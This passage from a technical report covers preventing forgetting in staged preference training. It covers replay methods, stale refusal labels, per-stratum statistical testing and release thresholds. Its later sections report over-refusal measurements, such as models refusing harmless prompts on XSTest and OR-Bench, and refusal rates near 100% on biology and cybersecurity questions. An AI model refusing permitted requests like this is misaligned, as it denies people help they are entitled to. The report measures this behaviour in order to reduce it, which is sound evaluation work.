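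While training on a new task, *COPR* keeps some old data in a buffer and requires the policy to stay as close to the old targets as it was when the task began. If the policy drifts further from them, the algorithm gives the old data more weight. *COPR* reports better results than other continual-learning methods according to reward scores, GPT-4 and human judges. Its benchmark combines assistant conversations, summaries of Reddit posts and film reviews, which differ more from each other than successive rounds of chat data usually do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also cites CPPO, another continual-learning method for training on human feedback.

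### Replaying old prompts with fresh responses

Developers can instead keep only the prompts. The current policy answers them again, and a person, a reward model or an automatic check judges the new answers. This keeps the data on-policy, so the results of Shenfeld and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues suggest this method should disturb other skills less. It takes more computation, and developers must keep each old task's reward model or automatic check working. Under GRPO, a prompt still adds no reward gradient when all the new answers succeed.

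An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at a previous stage, can provide a gradient even when the current model's answer is already correct, as long as the two models assign different probabilities to the answer's tokens. In Wang and colleagues' version of this method, the current model answers a prompt from an earlier stage. The checkpoint from that stage then gives its own probabilities for every token of the answer, and training moves the current model's probabilities towards them. The method can't improve much on the checkpoint, and it also copies the checkpoint's mistakes.

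Wang and colleagues applied this method to the model that had completed all four stages, drawing prompts equally from each. They compared it with fine-tuning on stored correct responses from specialist models, and with averaging the parameters of the four checkpoints:

| Method | Mathematics | Search | Shop tasks | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after all four stages) | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
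| Fresh responses, earlier checkpoints as teachers | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Fine-tuning on stored correct responses | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Averaged parameters | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |

Fresh responses brought the search score back to its earlier peak and recovered most of the gain in mathematics, with little loss in the newer skills. Because this repaired forgetting that had already happened, it doesn't show how well the same method would work if developers used it throughout training.

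### Replaying the best past responses

To remedy forgetting in Llama 2, Meta stored good responses from earlier rounds and fine-tuned on them again. This can restore a skill that the current policy no longer shows in its own answers, so it makes sense for rhyming verse. The risk is that supervised training on stored responses is the kind of training that causes most forgetting elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues found that stored responses restored search and mathematics performance slightly better than fresh ones, but the instruction-following score fell from 84.8 to 53.6 even though the mixture included correct responses to instruction-following prompts. In *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models in stages, naive supervised fine-tuning also rapidly degraded general ability, even with a broad mixture and replay of general data. DPO was much more robust, so the project used it to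 prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

One compromise is to have the current model write its own responses just before a new stage begins, so that they at least start out close to what it would write. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a very small model on addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and self-generated replay eliminated its forgetting. In a more realistic test on language modelling, a KL penalty on the replayed data led to the least forgetting, and ordinary next-token training on the same data did almost as well. The KL penalty discourages any departure from the old model's predictions on the replayed text, including how uncertain they were.

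This result offers some support for the previous section's suggestion of applying a KL penalty only to reserved prompts. But the experiments didn't use preference labels, and forgetting also depended on model size, dataset size and learning rates.

### Replaying pretraining text

For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI combined reinforcement learning from human feedback with ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. In outline, it added one term to the usual reward and KL penalty:

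$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the pretraining text. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, describe this as a way to limit the loss of general abilities better than a KL penalty alone.

Pretraining text is plentiful and needs no labels. Replaying it can help preserve factual knowledge and uncommon languages, if the sample includes them. But it contains few examples of the behaviour that preference training taught, such as politely declining a harmful request, so it does less to preserve the results of earlier preference rounds.

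### When old data is out of date

Replay makes sense only if developers still want the old behaviour. An answer that judges preferred in the old data may have been correct then but be wrong now. The judges may also have followed guidelines that the developers have since replaced, for example by rewarding long answers when the developers now want short ones.

Changes in refusal policy cause the most direct conflict. Suppose a model used to refuse questions about drug doses, and the developers decide that it should answer them. They collect 100 new pairs that prefer an answer, but the replayed data contains 300 similar pairs that prefer a refusal. If the policy treats all these prompts alike, the DPO loss is lowest at an implicit margin of

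$$\ln\frac{100}{300} \approx -1.1,$$

which still favours refusal relative to the reference model. Adding more replay makes the problem worse. An earlier checkpoint used as a teacher would also push the policy back towards refusing. Developers need to remove or relabel the affected stratum before they replay anything, and this is easier if they recorded which policy each label followed.

Old pairs can also go out of date because the model no longer makes the mistakes they correct. For example, a pair may contrast a decent response with one that breaks off in the middle, which an early version of the model wrote but the current one never would. Generating fresh responses avoids this problem, and labeling them with a current reward model avoids outdated labels if the developers have trained that reward model on the new guidelines.

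### How much replay is enough?

The interference formula gives a rough answer. Let $g_o$ be the gradient on old data and $g_n$ the gradient on new data. If a fraction $\rho$ of each batch is replay, one small step of size $\eta$ changes the old loss by about

$$-\eta\big[\rho\,\|g_o\|^2 + (1-\rho)\,g_o \cdot g_n\big].$$

If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is $-c$, the old loss stops rising when

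$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\frac{\|g_n\|}{\|g_o\|}.$$

With $c = 0.1$ and gradients of equal length, 9% replay is enough to prevent forgetting. But a well-learned skill has a small gradient, and if it is a tenth as long as the new one, 50% replay is needed. With less than that, the model forgets until the old gradient has grown enough to offset the new one. The right share of replay therefore depends on how much forgetting the developers will accept as well as on the data.

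Phan and colleagues compared several mixtures while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles images and text, to reason with verifiable rewards. They replayed data on locating objects and reading text in images. One mixture sampled each source in proportion to its size and another sampled all sources equally. A third limited the general data to half the volume of the reasoning data, or about a third of the total. The table shows four of their nine tests:

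| Training data | Segmentation (LISA) | Reading text in images | Visual mathematics (MathVerse) | Questions from blind users (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 | 50.8 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 | 62.5 |
| Replay, proportional to source size | 66.8 | 37.6 | 34.8 | 57.1 |
| Replay, equal sampling | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 54.1 |
| Replay, half the volume of reasoning data | 64.8 | 35.5 | 37.6 | 63.8 |
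| Equal sampling, adjusted weights (RECAP) | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 62.0 |

Reasoning-only training improved seven of the nine scores, although Phan and colleagues present the results as significant forgetting. The clear loss was in segmentation, which means outlining objects in a picture. Every replay mixture prevented that loss, but the three simple mixtures lowered visual mathematics scores by 3 to 6 points. Those three also did worse at reading text than training without replay, even though the replayed data covered that skill.

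Phan and colleagues' own method, RECAP, avoided these costs. For each objective $k$ it computes a convergence rate $c_k$, the ratio of the earlier average loss to the recent one, and an instability $i_k$, which measures how much the loss fluctuates. The weight of the objective is then

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\,e^{(c_k+i_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j+i_j)/T}},$$

with $K$ objectives and $T = 5$. An objective whose loss has settled has $c_k \approx 1$ and $i_k \approx 0$. One that is equally flat on average but has an instability of 0.3, as the reasoning reward did late in training, gets only about 6% more weight. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to explain a gain of almost 5 points in visual mathematics over equal sampling. Larger differences in weight early in training may have mattered, or the runs may have differed by chance, and repeated runs would help to tell.

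RECAP also gives more weight to objectives that are still changing, much as an informativeness score favours prompts with mixed outcomes. At $T = 5$ this is fairly harmless, because settled objectives keep nearly full weight. A much lower temperature could bring back the original problem by reducing the weight of skills the model has already mastered.

There is little evidence on how much replayed data to use in preference training. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used DPO to update a model's factual knowledge, with general preference data making up half of the training data. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell 0.8 points during DPO, after falling 6.3 points during earlier continued pretraining. The paper attributes part of this stability to replay but doesn't isolate its effect. Song, Tian and colleagues (2026) replayed general instructions at a fixed ratio during supervised training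 on specialised subjects, but the method description in *Ruyi2 Technical Report* doesn't give the ratio.

Developers can also choose which old examples to replay. *When to Review* (2026), a paper on continued pretraining, points out that uniform replay can waste training on examples the model still remembers while missing those it is likely to forget. It adapts spaced repetition, the method behind flashcard programs, to schedule reviews of individual examples. This could make replay more efficient, but it depends on detecting early signs of forgetting, which is hard when failures are rare. Safety prompts would therefore still need a minimum share of the replay.

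### Training on all domains together

Developers who already have all the data can train on every domain at once instead of in stages. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, contrast this joint training with training on domains in sequence and with merging separately trained models. They argue that joint training reduces forgetting because no domain is absent for long. Joint training also makes the system more complicated, because reward models, mathematical checks and simulated environments all have to run in the same training loop.

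Joint training doesn't stop a selector from neglecting easy prompts within a domain. Rastogi and colleagues trained a model on physics, chemistry, mathematics and general reasoning together. Before training, they sampled four answers to each question. They used a small set of the questions with four correct answers in the first 300 steps, to teach the answer format, and none in the remaining steps, which numbered about 5,700. SK Telecom also trains several capabilities together, but drops instruction-following prompts that the model already solves reliably.

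Wang and colleagues tried separating the skills instead. They fine-tuned a model on stored responses from all the domains, then used reinforcement learning to train a small set of additional parameters for each domain, with a router to choose among them. The model scored 21.0 in mathematics, 49.7 in search, 32.9 on shop tasks and 85.0 on instructions, the best overall balance in their comparison. This method limits interference between domains, but it depends on the router choosing the right parameters for each request. Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with joint reinforcement learning on all four domains.

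Replay is most useful when new preference data keeps arriving. Suppose developers collect 10,000 pairs in each of ten rounds. If they retrain on everything after each round, they process 550,000 pairs in total. If they train only on the new pairs plus an equal number of replayed ones, they process 190,000. But by the tenth round, each earlier round supplies only about 1,100 of the replayed pairs. If 2% of the first round's pairs involved harmful requests, random selection would replay about 22 of those 200 pairs.

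## How can losses on neglected prompts be detected?

Suppose developers test a model on 2,000 prompts, 40 of them harmful requests, and its rate of correct refusals falls from 99% to 79%. Harmful requests are 2% of the test, so the overall score falls by only 0.4 points. If the model gets about 90% of all the prompts right, the score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so developers would not notice the drop. They would easily notice it in the results for the 40 harmful requests alone, where the expected number of failures rises from 0.4 to 8.4.

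Anthropic found a loss concentrated in one category of requests when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of partners in 2026. The model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Almost all of the gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had only just added. Mythos Preview responded inappropriately to these requests more than 25% of the time, and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. This loss of over 20 points in one category lowered the overall score by only about 1.4 points. On a harder set of requests without the category, Mythos Preview scored 99.14% and Opus 4.6 scored 99.19%. The cause may have nothing to do with prompt selection, but a loss caused by selection would be just as easy to overlook.

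### Drawing the test prompts

Developers should choose test prompts without using the informativeness score. In the pool of 100,000 described earlier, a random test of 2,000 prompts would contain about 40 harmful requests. The same number of prompts drawn from those that pass the mixed-outcome filter would contain 0.8 on average, so the test would have the same gap as the training data. Developers can avoid this by setting aside a random sample of every stratum before they score any prompts. They can sample the small strata more heavily and still recover the overall average by weighting each stratum by its share of deployment.

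Developers shouldn't use the old model's answers to choose the test prompts either. If they keep only prompts that the old model once answered correctly, it will have got some of them right by luck, as in Qin and colleagues' reviews of mastered prompts, and the new model will seem worse even if nothing has changed. Both models need to give new answers to the whole test set.

### Counting answers that changed

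Even a separate score for each stratum can hide losses, because gains on some prompts can offset them. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple (2024) measured such losses with the negative flip rate, the share of test items that the old model answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. They fine-tuned successive base models on the same tasks with supervised learning. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday understanding, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong, so 10.44% must have gone from wrong to right.

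Their remedy adds a small set of parameters and trains them so that the adapted model imitates the new model on tokens it predicts correctly and the old model on the rest. This cut the negative flip rate in the Llama example by 41%. It also raised accuracy to 79.53%. If new errors had stayed the same share of all errors, the higher accuracy alone would explain about 60% of the reduction in negative flips.

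Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, applied the same idea to almost 30 combinations of models and training methods, using 12 public benchmarks. They counted answers that went from right to wrong as forgotten and answers that went from wrong to right as gained, then subtracted an estimate of the changes due to guessing. The table compares two base models with their released instruction-tuned versions, as percentages of all questions:

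| Group of questions | Qwen2.5-14B: forgotten | Gained | Llama 3.1 8B: forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.2 | 17.8 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Logic | 5.5 | 13.3 | 10.9 | 17.0 |
| Culture | 14.0 | 5.3 | 25.3 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 23.4 | 5.1 | 20.6 | 10.8 |
| Total | 8.0 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.4 |

Both totals suggest a slight improvement, but the Qwen model lost nearly a third of its originally correct answers to knowledge questions. Larger models generally forgot less. However, Harmon and colleagues grouped benchmarks with similar trends, which makes the groups look more different than they otherwise might. The "Culture" group has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. The comparison also covers every change between the base model and the release, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

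A model's answer can change without the model having lost knowledge. Some models trained heavily on code wrote their answers inside Python programs, and the scoring script missed them. Developers should read a sample of the changed answers before deciding what went wrong.

### Correcting for chance

On a question with $k$ options, a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it. If its accuracy is $\bar a$ and it guesses evenly, lucky guesses make up $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all its answers. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract

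$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a_{\text{old}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a_{\text{new}})$$

from the share of answers that went from right to wrong. With four options and accuracies of 80% and 70%, the correction is 2 points, so a raw loss of 10% becomes 8%. (The paper's own example gives about 6%, which doesn't match its formula.)

This correction is too small if the model guesses on the same questions both times. Suppose the old and new models know the same 60% of the answers and guess the rest among four options. Chance alone changes $0.4 \times \frac14 \times \frac34 = 7.5\%$ of answers from right to wrong. Both models are 70% accurate, so the formula subtracts only 3%, and the other 4.5% is wrongly counted as forgetting.

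Real models often repeat the same wrong answer, which reduces this problem. INTELLECT-2, which Harmon and colleagues think barely differs from its starting model, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains after the correction. A more direct check is to run the old model twice and count how many answers change. This also works for open-ended requests, where there are no options to guess from.

### McNemar's test

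Developers also need to know whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. McNemar's test answers this for two models tested on the same prompts. Here is an invented result for a stratum of 500:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 460 | 18 |
| Old model wrong | 5 | 17 |

The old model's score is 95.6% and the new one's is 93.0%. The 477 prompts on which the models agree say nothing about which is better, so the test ignores them. If the models were equally good, each of the other 23 prompts would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 5 is 1.1%. For larger counts, with $b$ losses and $c$ gains, developers can compare

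$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

with 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Here it is 7.35. A test that treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of prompts would give a probability of about 8%, and the loss would not count as significant.

If performance is equal, random changes are equally likely in both directions, so they make the test less sensitive but don't bias it. The test has little power in small strata. Five losses and no gains give a p-value of 6%, so significance at 5% requires at least six changes, and if there are exactly six, all must be in the same direction. The test also detects only a net loss. With 18 losses and 18 gains it shows no difference, even though some users' requests that used to work would now fail.

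### Rare failures need many different prompts

A model that never fails in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. By the earlier formula for the chance of seeing a failure, $n$ independent trials without one put an upper bound on the rate $f$, with 95% confidence, of

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a model complies with no more than 0.1% of harmful requests therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. A model that meets this limit can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

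Detecting a change in a rare failure rate takes even more data. If a model's failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the old and new models fail on unrelated prompts, developers need roughly 23,500 prompts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

Sampling many responses to a few prompts can't replace testing many different prompts. Suppose a model always fails on 2% of the harmful requests that people send and never on the others. If developers sample 100 responses to each of 30 random requests, there is a 55% chance that the model fails on none of them. All 3,000 responses would then be safe, even though the failure rate is 20 times the 0.1% bound they seem to support. If developers instead sampled one response to each of 3,000 different requests, about 60 would be unsafe.

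If $m$ responses to each of $K$ prompts have a correlation of $\rho$ within a prompt, they are worth about

$$\frac{Km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. For 30 prompts, 100 responses each and $\rho = 0.5$, that is 59. Repeated samples are still useful for finding prompts on which the model fails only occasionally. A test that takes one response at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, can miss such failures completely.

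### Testing refusal and over-refusal together

Recent models can still improve on harmful requests while getting worse on harmless ones. Anthropic reports that, on coding requests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, 25 of each of ten types, such as figures of speech ("kill time") and violence in video games. It also includes 200 harmful prompts, made by changing a few words in the harmless ones. People labelled each model response as compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%, but 13 of the 16 prompts it refused were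 of one type, questions about fictional characters' private details.

XSTest is small and entirely in English. A model that passes all 25 prompts of one type could still refuse up to 11% of similar ones, and a model that passes all 200 harmful prompts could still comply with up to about 1.5% of similar ones. The test has also become too easy. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists XSTest scores of 0.95 to 0.99 for six leading models in November 2025.

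*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test that was built automatically. One language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them to be harmless, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories, a hard set of about 1,000, and 600 harmful prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models.

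Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the supposedly harmless prompts were harmful before this vote, about 1.8% may still be harmful after it. A perfect model would therefore refuse almost 2% of them. The harmful share is probably higher in the hard set, which consists of prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Because the hard set collects mistakes made by models from 2024, a newer model could score better on it simply by making different mistakes.

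Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives more recent results from the company's own tests. They cover harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, both without a system prompt and with the one used on its chat site, claude.ai:

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests: no system prompt | claude.ai | Over-refusal: no system prompt | claude.ai |
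|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The system prompt makes all three models safer and slightly more likely to over-refuse, so developers have to test each version that people will use. Without a system prompt, illegal substances again account for most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to give an injection dose, then described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and counted many such responses as failures, even when they discouraged drug use.

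A judge that checks only whether the model refused could miss this pattern. *RefusalBench* found that nine of 18 leading models hedge but still help with requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. *RefusalBench* (2026) also shows why a single refusal rate is misleading. It uses Youden's $J$, which for refusals is

$$J = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless}).$$

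$J$ is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

Low over-refusal in a general test doesn't rule out frequent refusals in a specialist field. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 of 1,490 requests, while the eight other models refused none. Safeguards outside the model can matter even more. Claude Fable 5 over-refused only 0.01% of requests in Anthropic's test, which left out the extra safeguards that users encounter in the released product. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. The two tests used different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

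### Other languages and unreliable judges

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* combines several languages in one measure of the change in safety since the previous model. If such a measure averaged 40 languages equally, a fall of 20 points in one of them would lower it by only half a point. Anthropic reports results for Mythos Preview and earlier models separately for each of seven languages. Opus 4.6, for example, refused 1.11% of harmless requests in Hindi and 0.39% in English. All seven languages have many speakers and plenty of text on the web, so the results are little evidence of how the models behave in Maltese or Swahili.

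Translated test prompts miss requests that people make only in one language or country, so developers also need some prompts written by fluent speakers.

Errors by automatic judges are a further problem when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% appears to fail 2.1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% appears to fail 2.8% of the time, so a tenfold increase in harmful responses looks like a small change. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses in another language, the model's apparent failure rate there will be more than twice as high even if it behaves identically.

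Small errors in detecting refusals matter more now that models refuse fewer harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues detected refusals on their full set by searching for keywords, and on samples the results differed from GPT-4's judgement by 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. Differences of this size were acceptable for a model that refused 49% of harmless prompts, but they are larger than most of the over-refusal rates Anthropic now reports.

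Fluent speakers can check every response the judge flags to remove false alarms, which takes little work when there are few flags. Developers can measure how much the judge misses by giving it 100 responses that speakers have confirmed as harmful. If it catches them all, it probably misses no more than 3% of similar ones. Developers also need to use the same judge and instructions for the old and new models, since changing the wording alone can change the measured rate of harm. A judge's general preference for the new model can't replace these tests, because win rates can rise while benchmark accuracy falls.

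### Release thresholds for each stratum

Developers should set thresholds before they see the results, based on how serious a failure would be. For dangerous requests, the threshold can be a maximum failure rate, such as 0.1%. For everyday requests or those in a rare language, it can be a maximum drop in performance from the old model, such as two percentage points.

A new model shouldn't pass just because a test shows no significant loss, since a small test will rarely detect one. A better rule is that the confidence interval must exclude losses above the limit. In the worked example of 500 prompts, the measured loss is 2.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 4.5. The new model would fail a two-point limit. Even with a four-point limit, the developers would need to test more prompts, because the interval extends above four.

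When developers test many strata, some will give false alarms by chance. If they test 40 independent strata at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they should expect two false alarms on average, and have an 87% chance of at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.125% here. But McNemar's test then needs at least 11 changes, even if all are in the same direction, so real losses in small strata will often go unnoticed.

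A second test is usually a better solution. When a stratum's result is significant at the 5% level, developers can collect new prompts in that stratum and test again. If nothing has changed, the chance that any of the 40 strata fails both tests is about 10%. The second test has to use new prompts because some of the chance error in the first result would recur with the old ones.

Strict limits on rare harms also cause false alarms. Suppose developers set a failure limit of 0.1% and require zero failures on 3,000 prompts in each of ten categories. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01% passes any one category 74% of the time, but all ten only 5% of the time. Larger tests that allow a few failures cause fewer false alarms. With 10,000 prompts per category, up to four failures still keep the upper bound on the failure rate below 0.1%, and the same model passes all ten categories 96% of the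 time. Ten such tests take 100,000 prompts, so developers may have to reserve limits this strict for the most dangerous categories. If they train on the prompts that revealed a loss, they also need new prompts to check whether the training fixed it.
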